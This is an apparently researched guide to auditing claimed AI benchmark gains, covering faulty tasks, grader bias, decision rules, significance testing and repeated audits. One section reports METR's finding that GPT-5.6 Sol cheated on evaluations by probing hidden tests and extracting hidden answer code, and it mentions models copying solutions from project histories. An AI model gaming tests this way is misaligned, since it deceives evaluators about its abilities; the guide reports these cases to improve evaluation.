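The best published score on these tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound even by the lower count of broken ones, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes can explain some of these passes. Such tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The remaining passes needed good guesses, luck or knowledge of the original fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

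### Wrong answers in expert benchmarks

Expert authors also make mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of its mathematics benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, together 42% of the original 350. This percentage, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, is a share of the whole benchmark.

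After the correction, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This would be expected if the old errors had mostly marked right answers from every model as wrong. The similar rankings are much less reassuring for models 2 points apart than for models 20 points apart, because a few corrected answers could change the order of models with such close scores.

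Even a few wrong answers in the key matter on a small benchmark. EVMBench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether AI agents can find security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its key contains 120 flaws taken from human audits. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed only the most recent part of the key, where models were least likely to have memorised the answers, and concluded that at least four of the flaws listed as serious could not be exploited. One attack relied on numbers wrapping round when they went below zero, but that version of the programming language stops the program instead.

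Four entries are 3.3% of the key, more than the gain in the worked case. A model that correctly ignored them would lose marks that a model reporting them would gain. OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people judge such benchmarks, but it published technical reasons that other specialists can check.

### Finding faulty questions from the marks

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose which questions experts should review first, since reviewing all of them is expensive. If a benchmark measures one ability, better models should be more likely to answer each question correctly. A question that strong models often miss and weak models often get right is therefore suspicious.

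They start from the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $z$ is the question's difficulty. The probability of a right answer rises with ability on every question, so success on one question should never correlate negatively with success on another. The method calculates these correlations from many models' results and puts the questions with the lowest average correlations at the top of the reading list.

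Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents 84% as the result across all nine, but Truong and colleagues wrote "up to 84%". The percentage covers only the most suspicious questions, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of a benchmark's questions are faulty.

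Reviewers examined the first 100 questions in one set of results from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and found about 30 invalid. One question was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer in the key, and about 28 had grading faults. For example, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so a model's score depended partly on how it wrote numbers.

Such faults can greatly change a ranking when scores are close together. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after a revision. The paper credits an earlier team with the corrections, so the rise is evidence for fixing faulty questions rather than for the Stanford method. However, an expert guided by that method found 16 invalid questions that the earlier team had missed.

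Grading errors can also favour the weaker model. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a prompt in heavy slang that asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks because they avoided the harmful stereotype.

The method needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, so an auditor who has tested only two would have to use published results from others. A low correlation can also mean that a sound question tests a different skill, so an expert has to make the final decision.

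### When a language model does the marking

A program cannot easily judge an explanation or an essay, so developers often use another language model to grade such answers. These graders tend to favour answers that are longer or more confident, answers shown in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. If a new model writes longer answers than the old one, the grader may give it a higher score even when human readers would see no improvement.

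The usual safeguard is to have people mark a sample and report how well the grader agrees with them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that high agreement is not enough. In simulations with marks from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, where 1 is perfect. The risk fell to the intended 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement reduced the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37% of the time when agreement was 0.81.

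A likely reason is that these measures combine errors from all the answers, while a comparison is biased when errors differ between the groups. A very consistent grader can make the problem worse, because it has so little random error that even a small bias looks statistically significant.

In a demonstration by Arawjo, six language models marked 860 real essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average marks agreed with those of trained human raters at 0.66, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". A standard test on the models' marks found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human marks for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

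Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a method that uses the human-marked sample to correct the machine's marks. For a comparison of two models, let $d$ be the grader's difference on a task (+1, 0 or −1, as in the earlier paired comparison) and $h$ the difference according to human markers. In its simplest form,

$$\text{corrected gain} = \text{average of } d \text{ on all tasks} + \text{average of } (h-d) \text{ on the human-marked tasks}$$

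The second term estimates how much the grader's bias has changed the measured gain, and its uncertainty is included in the final error bar. A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine's marks less weight when they are less accurate. In the essay example, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to mark by hand, it found a significant difference 5% of the time, about the intended rate.

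The auditor has to choose the human-marked tasks at random, use the same ones for both models, and avoid adjusting the grader after seeing them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per model and provides free software, evalstats, that does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The human marks must also be accurate, because the method assumes they are correct.

A small sample can expose a large bias, but it cannot confirm a small gain. If the auditor marks $m$ of $N$ tasks by hand, the corrected result is about as precise as one based on

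$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)}$$

human-marked tasks, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $d$. Suppose a model grader marked the 500 tasks in the worked case and was right 90% of the time, with independent errors on the two models' answers. Then $\rho^2$ would be about 0.45, and 30 human-marked tasks would be worth about 52. The standard error of the gain would be 6.7 points, compared with 2.2 points with perfect marks. With a grader that was right 99% of the time, 100 human-marked tasks would be worth about 377, and the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. For a claim of 2 points, the auditor therefore needs either an extremely accurate grader or enough people to mark most of the answers.

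### Missing tasks and cheating in the logs

Even with a perfect grader, missing attempts can change a score by more than the claimed gain, as in the earlier example of 477 tasks out of 500.

Excluding tasks can be just as misleading, even when the tasks really are faulty. Suppose an old and a new model each solve 310 of 500 tasks, and the developer then excludes 15 tasks as faulty. If the old model had solved ten of these and the new model none, the scores become 61.9% and 63.9%, so a tie becomes a 2-point gain. To prevent this, someone who does not know which tasks each model passed should decide which ones to exclude.

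Logs can also show that a model got the right result in the wrong way. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using disallowed methods. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

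The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as successes instead of failures multiplies the estimate by at least 24, while the top of the first interval is eight times the bottom. The other two estimates fall far outside that interval because it covers only sampling error under one scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

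These results include only the cheating that METR detected. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another auditor could find a different rate even with the same scoring rule.

Even a much lower rate of cheating could change which model scores higher in the worked case. Suppose the new model cheated on 15 of its 320 solved tasks. If the auditor counts those attempts as successes, the gain stays at 2 points. If the auditor counts them as failures, the new model's score drops to 61%, a point below the old one's. If the auditor discards those 15 tasks for both models and the old model solved 62% of the rest, the gain is 0.9 points. For a claim about solving tasks as instructed, cheating should count as failure.

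### An order for checking the records

The auditor should begin with the checks that take the least work, such as whether the set of logs is complete, because marking answers by hand is of little use if logs are missing.

1. Count the attempts. Eight runs of two models on 500 tasks should produce 8,000 records. Time stamps, run numbers and bills may also reveal runs that the developer left out, perhaps in order to report the best one.
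2. Recompute both scores from the individual marks, counting missing attempts first as failures and then as successes.
3. List every excluded task, with the reason and the date of the decision. Then recalculate the gain with those tasks restored.
4. Compare the tasks with published lists of faults, and recalculate the gain on the sound tasks only.
5. Mark answers by hand without knowing which model wrote them. The best place to start is the tasks on which the models received different marks, about 117 in one pair of runs, because the measured gain comes entirely from these. A random sample of the other tasks can then show whether grading errors have hidden real differences.
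6. Read the logs of successful attempts from both models for signs of cheating or memorised solutions, and calculate the gain under each reasonable scoring rule.

If the gain stays above the agreed margin throughout, the errors do not affect the verdict. If the verdict depends on one disputed choice, the auditor should publish the result under each option, as METR did, and explain which one fits the wording of the claim.

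## Rules for confirming, rejecting or withholding a verdict

Once the records are in order, the auditor must turn a measured gain and its standard error into a verdict. Suppose that in the worked case the auditor runs each model ten times and measures a gain of 1.5 points. For the claim that the new model is better on tasks of this kind, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.7. The interval includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant, but it also includes the 2 points the developer claimed.

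A measurement of 1.5 is about twice as likely if the true gain is 2 points as if it is zero, so the data slightly favor a 2-point gain over none. The result is "not significant", which means only that the check could not rule out a gain of zero. An auditor who can only say "pass" or "fail" would probably fail this claim, and many readers would conclude that the new model is no better than the old one.

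### Three verdicts

An auditor therefore needs three verdicts. A claim is confirmed if the data rule out, at an agreed risk of error, every true gain that would make it false. It is contradicted if the data rule out every true gain that would make it true. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The measured gain of 1.5 points is inconclusive both for the claim that there is some gain and for the claim that the gain is at least 2 points.

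An inconclusive verdict is easy to misuse. A developer can truthfully announce that auditors found nothing wrong, while a critic can announce that they failed to confirm the claim. The auditor can make such misuse harder by publishing the interval around the estimated gain with the verdict and stating how many more tasks or runs would probably settle the question.

### How measurement laboratories decide

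Laboratories that test physical products have the same problem. If a jar must contain at least 250 grams of marmalade and the scale shows 251, the true weight may still be 249. The standard guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known to laboratories as JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology adopted from a joint committee of measurement bodies. Two shorter guides apply it to everyday testing, ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) and the British accreditation service UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024). ILAC was the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories. According to UKAS (2026), a new organisation took over that role in January 2026 and has since replaced ILAC's guide with a technically equivalent one.

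A decision rule specifies how a laboratory will account for measurement uncertainty when it accepts or rejects an item. Under the simplest rule, simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value meets the requirement. If the measured value is exactly on the limit, there is about a 50% chance that the item actually falls short. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because the maker and the buyer both bear the consequences of wrong decisions.

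The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the required value and the measured value needed to pass. Laboratories usually express its width as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty $U$, which is about two standard errors. Among the common choices ILAC lists, a guard band of $U$ keeps the risk of wrongly accepting an item below 2.5%, and one of $0.83U$ keeps it below 5%.

The guides call the chance of accepting a faulty item the consumer's risk, because the buyer often bears the loss, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In an audit of an AI model, these are the risks of false confirmation and missed confirmation. For a given measurement, a wider guard band always reduces the risk of false confirmation and increases the risk of missed confirmation. OIML gives the example of a factory where 4.2% of ball bearings are faulty. A guard band cuts the faulty bearings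 that reach customers to 0.1% of production, but the factory also rejects good bearings equal to about 7.5% of production. More precise measurement or more consistent production can reduce both risks.

Simple acceptance is a legitimate rule only if the parties also limit the uncertainty. UKAS gives the example of an item whose value must lie between −1 and 1 and is measured at 0.5. If the standard error is 0.1, the item almost certainly meets the requirement. The probability that it does is 37% if the standard error is 2, and 8% if it is 10. A rule that ignores uncertainty passes the item in all three cases. UKAS considers such a rule worthless, even when the customer offers to accept the risk, because nobody can say what the risk is.

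The worked case has the same weakness. If the auditor accepts any measured gain of at least 2 points, a model that is only as good as its baseline will pass about 4% of the time with ten runs of each, but about 18% of the time with one run of each. A developer who wanted to pass without a real gain would therefore ask for fewer runs.

### Applying the rules to "at least 2 points"

Suppose the developer claims the true gain is at least 2 points, and the standard error is 1.14 points. A guard band that holds false confirmation to 5% has to be 1.645 standard errors wide, or 1.9 points. The auditor then confirms the claim only if the measured gain is at least 3.9 points. With a matching guard band on the other side, the auditor contradicts the claim only if the measured gain is 0.1 points or less.

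| True gain | Simple acceptance: confirmed | Guard bands: confirmed | Guard bands: inconclusive | Guard bands: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | under 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 point | 19% | under 1% | 77% | 22% |
| 2 points | 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 points | 81% | 22% | 77% | under 1% |
| 4 points | 96% | 54% | 46% | under 1% |

Under simple acceptance, an auditor confirms a claimed gain of 2 points 19% of the time when the true gain is only 1 point. The guard band almost eliminates this error, but the auditor then also withholds confirmation 78% of the time when the true gain is 3 points. With the wider guard band of $U$, the auditor would need a measured gain of 4.3 points to confirm the claim, which would happen only 13% of the time when the true gain is 3 points.

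The second guard band protects the developer. Publicly calling a company's claim false can do lasting damage, so the auditor should have clear evidence first. OIML makes the comparison with speeding tickets: if a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, the police must measure about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

Laboratories also use rules with more than two outcomes. ILAC describes one whose outcomes are pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional results cover measurements inside the guard bands, where the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%. Under this rule, the measured 1.5 would be a conditional fail. For AI claims, it seems better to merge the conditional results into one inconclusive verdict, because a developer could easily report a conditional pass as a pass in a press release.

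Under UKAS's three-way rule for diodes, the laboratory accepts a diode if it has at least a 95% chance of meeting the specification, rejects it if the chance is 90% or less, and otherwise sets it aside as undetermined. An auditor should not copy those thresholds. A manufacturer can sensibly discard a part that is 90% likely to be good, but an auditor who contradicted a claim that was 90% likely to be true would usually be wrong.

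The table also shows that if the true gain is exactly 2 points, the claim "at least 2 points" will be inconclusive 90% of the time, however many tasks and runs the auditor uses, because the true value lies on the boundary. A developer who believes the gain is 2 points should therefore claim less, such as the 1-point minimum in the earlier specification of the worked case. To confirm "at least 1 point" with 80% power when the true gain is 2 points, the auditor would need about 23 runs of each model if the claim covers only these 500 tasks, or about 4,000 tasks with ten runs each if it covers tasks of this kind in general.

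### Paired significance tests

Instead of comparing an interval with a required value, evaluators often use a significance test to check whether there is any gain at all. When each model is run once and its answers are marked right or wrong, the usual choice is McNemar's test (1947). It uses only the tasks on which the models disagree and calculates how likely the split would be if each disagreement were decided by a coin toss, as in the earlier example with five disagreements.

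In the first version of the worked case, the new model alone solved 40 tasks and the old model alone solved 30. The chance of at least 40 heads in 70 tosses of a fair coin is about 14%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. To reach significance, the new model would have had to solve 43 of these 70 tasks alone, a lead of 3.2 points.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to detect small losses in accuracy. Engineers often make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer digits, then need to know whether it makes more mistakes. The Amazon team tested altered versions of several open models on six benchmarks with about 25,000 questions in total, or about 20,000 for the largest model.

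Four changes that should not affect accuracy, such as rerunning the same command or using different hardware, still altered between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks, but none showed a significant loss. One cheaper version of an 8-billion-parameter model did, scoring 0.79 points lower with a p-value of about 0.00002 in the pooled test. An earlier rule of thumb treated losses of up to 2 points as negligible, so it would have missed this one.

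Kübler and colleagues also say that their method can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation, but the evidence for that is weaker. They use three tests to combine results across benchmarks. The first pools all the questions, the second looks for the largest drop on any one benchmark relative to its noise, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. For the 0.3-point drop, the three tests gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The team flags a model if any of the three is below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. The model with the 0.3-point drop was also one of 13 altered versions that they tested, so an occasional false alarm would not be surprising.

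The method can detect such small losses because it compares two versions of the same model. In the 0.3-point case, the two versions received different marks on only about 4% of the questions, which gave a standard error of 0.14 points. The two models in the worked case disagree on about 23% of tasks, so even 20,000 tasks with one run each would give a standard error of 0.34 points. When each question's score is averaged over several runs rather than marked right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' results at random on each question and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

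They also suggest saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to receive different marks. They ran one model ten times on a large benchmark and found that nearly half the questions received the same mark every time. Removing those questions still kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements with two cheaper versions of the model. This makes sense for small changes to one model, but it could ruin a check of a new model, because a real improvement might appear on tasks the old model failed all ten times.

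Passing the test does not show that a model is as good as the original. Kübler and colleagues note that a model that barely passes might still be slightly worse. Almost every degraded model would pass a check with few questions, so anyone who wants to claim that nothing has changed needs a different kind of test.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that two models are equally good. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say 1 point either way. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is at least 1 point worse and the other to rule out that it is at least 1 point better. If both succeed at the 5% level, the auditor confirms equivalence. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie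 between −1 and +1.

Confirming equivalence takes many runs because the whole interval has to fit inside the margin. With ten runs of each model on the same 500 tasks, the standard error is 0.61 points and the 90% interval extends almost exactly 1 point on either side, so the auditor could not confirm equivalence within a 1-point margin even if the measured difference were zero. To have 80% power if the models are truly equal, the check would need about 32 runs of each, or 32,000 attempts, compared with the 8,000 that are enough to detect a 2-point gain on those tasks. Fewer attempts would be enough if one model were a compressed copy of the other and the two nearly always agreed.

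A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests, which checks whether the new model is at most 1 point worse. The measured gain of 1.5 points was inconclusive as evidence of a gain on tasks of this kind, but it is enough to confirm non-inferiority, because the data rule out a true loss of more than 0.4 points with a 5% risk of error. That may be all a customer needs to know if the new model costs half as much to run.

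The margin has to reflect what users would notice, because a generous margin makes the test too easy to pass. The margin can also hide a slow decline. If a developer shows that each of five successive releases is at most 1 point worse than the one before, the last could be up to 5 points worse than the original. An auditor can prevent this by comparing every release with the same early version.

### Bayesian models

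A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the developer's claim is true, which a significance test does not. It requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible gain was before the test. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution.

For the measured gain of 1.5 points, a prior that treats all gains as equally plausible gives a 91% probability that the new model is better and a 33% probability that it is at least 2 points better. A sceptic who expects most gains of this kind to be small might instead use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, which lowers the probabilities to 81% and 4%. The new model is probably better under both priors, but the data contain so little information that the probability of a gain of at least 2 points depends heavily on the choice of prior. An auditor can report both results so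 that readers can see this dependence.

HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluation results. A hierarchical model represents the grouping in the data, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. In a simple version, the probability $p_{mt}$ that model $m$ solves task $t$ is

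$$\log\frac{p_{mt}}{1-p_{mt}} = a_m - d_t$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_t$ is the task's difficulty. The analysis estimates all the difficulties together and assumes that they come from a common distribution. If a task has only one or two runs, its estimate moves towards the average for similar tasks, so one lucky success has less influence. Repeated runs of a task share the same $d_t$, so the analysis does not mistake ten answers to one question for ten independent questions.

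*LearnLM* (2024), a Google study of AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each participant played a learner with every system several times and each expert made several assessments.

The method is most useful to an auditor when the data are sparse or have several levels, such as a few runs on each of many long tasks. With 500 independent tasks and equal numbers of runs, it usually gives much the same interval as a paired comparison. It also adds assumptions that the auditor has to check. For example, the equation above assumes that a task that is hard for one model is equally hard for the other. If the new model has improved only at database work, the auditor has to add a term for that kind of task to avoid misjudging where the gain came from.

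An auditor who uses a Bayesian analysis still needs a decision rule. The auditor might confirm a claim if its posterior probability is at least 95%, contradict it if the probability is at most 5%, and otherwise call it inconclusive. If the prior makes all gains equally plausible, this rule gives the same verdicts as the 5% guard bands.

### Stopping early

Large evaluations are expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tests, each with 1,000 questions repeated five times, which takes a million model calls to evaluate one model. An auditor who looks at the results along the way will want to stop once the answer seems clear.

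Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly, and stopping at the first significant result, increases the error rate. Suppose the two models are equally good, and the auditor runs the 500 tasks in random order, tests the gain after every 100, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. The first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each later test adds to the risk. The chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is about 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each one includes all the earlier tasks. Half of these false alarms favour the new model, so the auditor would confirm a gain that doesn't exist about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

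If the auditor fixes the number of looks in advance, stricter thresholds can restore the 5% false-positive rate. For five equally spaced looks, one standard plan from clinical trials requires a measured gain of at least 2.41 standard errors at every look, instead of 1.96. Another requires 4.56 standard errors at the first look, falling to 2.04 at the last. The second plan rarely stops the check early, but it loses almost no power if the check runs to the end.

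Audit runs often stop earlier than planned because of budget limits, interim results or the withdrawal of a model, according to *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of whether AI models understand financial charts. Ordinary tests are invalid if the data influenced when the run stopped, but an anytime-valid test keeps its error rate even if the auditor checks after every task and stops at any moment.

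One such test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each disagreement between the models, stakes 10% of the current total on the new model. A win multiplies the total by 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, so the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is provably at most 5%. The auditor can therefore confirm a gain as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most that risk of error. If the new model won 64 of 118 disagreements in the worked case, the total would be about 1.5 units, which is almost no evidence.

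The guarantee depends on the bets being fair when the models are equal. Related questions can make the bets unfair, because the result on one question may help predict the next. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* therefore combines each group of related questions into a single score and bets on the independent groups. An auditor of coding models could similarly group tasks by software project, but a benchmark with a dozen projects would then provide only a dozen bets.

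Early stopping saves the most evaluation when the models differ widely in performance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied an anytime-valid method to the published results of 395 models. Halfway through MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method had settled the order of only half of the 190 pairs among twenty models chosen from near the top. In a simulation, dropping each model once it was clear whether it belonged in the top three used 22% of the full budget. Keeping every model until this was clear for all of them used 84%.

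*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, warns that comparing close models may require almost the whole benchmark. An auditor checking a claimed 2-point gain should therefore expect sequential testing to save little if the claim is roughly true, though it may save a good deal if the new model is much worse than claimed. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the repeated statistical checks need some extra computing, but the savings often outweigh it.

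A check that stops early tends to exaggerate the gain, because it is most likely to stop just after a run of lucky results. The auditor should therefore report an interval designed for early stopping.

### What a confirmation is worth

The false-confirmation rate is the share of false claims that pass. Someone reading a certificate needs to know the share of confirmed claims that are false, which also depends on the share of all tested claims that are true.

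Take 2,000 claims of a 2-point gain, of which one in ten is true and the rest involve no gain at all. Suppose each check confirms 2.5% of the false claims. With the 15% power of a single run in the worked case, auditors would confirm 30 of the 200 true claims and 45 of the 1,800 false ones. Only 30 of the 75 confirmations, or 40%, would be right. If the checks had 80% power, auditors would confirm 160 true claims and the same 45 false ones, so 78% would be right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is true, the share of confirmations that are right is

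$$\frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-confirmation rate}}$$

| Share of claims that are true | Confirmations that are right at 15% power | Confirmations that are right at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 78% |
| 50% | 86% | 97% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99% |

The lower a test's statistical power, the more a confirmation depends on how plausible the gain was beforehand. A gain from a known improvement, such as more training on code, may start with good odds of being real, much better than those of a gain that a developer found by trying 50 small changes and reporting the best.

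Factories can measure how often items that pass or fail inspection are good. In an example from OIML, a machine makes resistors of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. Inspectors with a fast but imperfect meter accept 84 of the 100, and 83 of those are good. They reject 16, of which seven are also good. A resistor that passes has a 99% chance of being good, up from 90% before the test, but one that fails still has a 44% chance. Likewise, when most claims are true, a failed check is weak evidence that a claim is false unless the check had high power.

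Nobody has comparable records for AI claims, so any figure for $\pi$ is a guess. Laboratories have a similar problem with unfamiliar instruments. According to ILAC, some think that without a history for the instrument or its model, a laboratory can state only the risk for that particular measurement, not an average over many instruments. The difference matters because a rule with an average false-acceptance risk of 2% can still accept a particular instrument whose own risk is close to 50%. A developer's good record would be relevant evidence, but it should not turn a borderline measurement into a confirmation.

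### Who should choose the rule, and when

Statistics can show what each rule would do, but they cannot determine how to trade one error against the other. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice a business decision that involves costs. In the simplest case, an auditor who wants to minimise the expected cost should confirm a claim if

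$$P(\text{claim is true}) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false confirmation and $C_M$ is the cost of a missed one. If a false confirmation costs four times as much, the claim needs a probability above 80%. The usual demand for 95% makes sense if it costs 19 times as much. That may be reasonable before a hospital relies on a model, but seems excessive for a programmer who can switch back to the old model the next day.

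The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) leaves the choice of decision rule to the recipient of the laboratory's statement, who also bears the risk of a wrong decision. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires the laboratory to agree on the rule with its customer unless the specification already contains one. This works well when a buyer orders a test of goods it is about to use.

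The customer for an AI audit is often the developer, which loses from a missed confirmation and may gain from a false one. It therefore has reason to prefer simple acceptance and few runs. The people who rely on the verdict, such as buyers, insurers or regulators, should set the acceptable risk of false confirmation, either directly or through a published standard. The developer should choose the wording and margin of its claim, and the auditor should calculate how many tasks and runs the rule requires. If nobody represents the people who rely on the verdict, the auditor can at least publish the verdict under both simple acceptance and a 5% guard band.

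The parties have to agree on these rules before anyone sees the results. Suppose the auditor measures a gain of 3 points with the same standard error of 1.14. Under simple acceptance, the auditor would confirm "at least 2 points". With a 5% guard band, the verdict on that claim would be inconclusive, and with an ordinary significance test, the auditor would confirm that there is some gain. Each rule is defensible, so afterwards the developer could argue for the first and a competitor for the second. Knowing which rule gives which answer might influence even an honest auditor. If the auditor can pick the most favourable of several tests, the real error rate will be higher than the stated one, as with the three tests that Kübler's team combined.

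The written rule should state the exact claim and margin, the thresholds for confirming the claim, rejecting it or withholding a verdict, the sources of variation that the interval covers, the number of tasks and runs, and the conditions for stopping early. It should also say how the auditor will treat crashes, cheating and faulty tasks, since any of these can move the measured gain across a threshold. If something unexpected forces a change to the rule, the auditor can report the verdicts under both the original and the revised rule.

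## When audits are repeated and disagree

Two auditors can agree on every rule in advance, make no mistakes and still reach different verdicts. Suppose each checks whether the new model in the worked case is better on tasks of this kind. Each writes 500 fresh tasks, runs both models ten times and confirms a gain if it is statistically significant. If the true gain is 2 points, each auditor has a 42% chance of confirming it.

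If a gain is real and two sound, independent audits each have a 42% chance of confirming it, both will confirm it about 18% of the time (0.42 × 0.42) and neither will about 34% of the time. In the remaining 49% or so, one confirms it and the other doesn't, so a split is the most likely outcome. Two audits with 80% power each would still split about a third of the time.

### What a split verdict is worth

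A split between audits is evidence for the claimed gain. The table compares how often each outcome occurs if the gain is real and if there is none.

| Outcome of two audits | True gain of 2 points | No gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both confirm | 18% | under 0.1% |
| One confirms | 49% | 5% |
| Neither confirms | 34% | 95% |

If one of two audits confirms the gain and the other doesn't, the split supports the claim, because that result is about ten times as likely with a 2-point gain as with none. Two failures to confirm count against the claim, but less strongly than a split counts for it, because they are about three times as likely with no gain as with a 2-point gain.

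If two sound audits each have a standard error of 1.14 points, their measured gains will also differ, by 1.3 points on average and by at least 2 points about one time in five.

Repeated audits can disagree even about which model is ahead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of replications, each comparing two systems with five runs per system. When the true difference was half the standard deviation of a single run, the two replications ranked the systems in opposite orders in 33.7% of cases. This fell to 10.6% at one standard deviation and 0.16% at two. The simulation assumes independent, normally distributed runs with the same spread for both systems, which real tests only approximate. The paper also reports a measured effect that changed from +23.3 to −9.3 points between nominally identical repetitions.

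The coding agents that Bjarnason's team measured had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, so half a standard deviation is 0.75 points. If the new model were really 0.75 points better on a fixed set of tasks, two five-run audits would have a one-in-three chance of disagreeing about which model was better. With a 2-point gain, the chance would be about 3%.

### Two audits on the same tasks

Auditors who reuse the same 500 tasks agree more often because they share the same question-sampling error, not because they are more accurate. If those tasks happen to suit the new model, both auditors will overestimate the gain. Under the earlier assumption, question sampling makes up 20% of the variance with one run of each model. With ten runs it makes up 71%, and this part of the error is the same in both audits.

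Each audit still has 42% power to confirm the claim about tasks of this kind. But both audits now confirm it about 30% of the time, neither does about 46% of the time, and they disagree only 24% of the time. Readers may take the second audit as independent support, even though much of the agreement comes from the tasks the audits share.

Pooling two audits raises the power to about 70% if they use different tasks, but only to 47% if they use the same tasks, because pooling is then equivalent to one audit with 20 runs of each model. An analyst who wrongly treated two audits on the same tasks as independent would underestimate the standard error and confirm a nonexistent gain about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

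Both auditors can use the same 500 tasks to test the narrower claim about those tasks, because each auditor's runs are separate. Any faults in the answer key still affect both audits.

### Why announced gains shrink on retest

Developers choose which results to announce, so the announced results tend to be lucky ones. Suppose a developer runs the new model ten times and publishes the best score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that score will be about 2.3 points above the model's average. If the developer compares it with the old model's average, the new model will seem better by more than the gain in the worked case, even if the two models are equally good. The best of five runs would add 1.7 points, and the best of two would add 0.8. If the developer published the best of ten runs for both models, the two errors would cancel on average.

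Gains can shrink even if the developer runs each test only once, because teams try many changes and announce those that seem to work. If the true gains from such changes average zero and have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected result of a retest is

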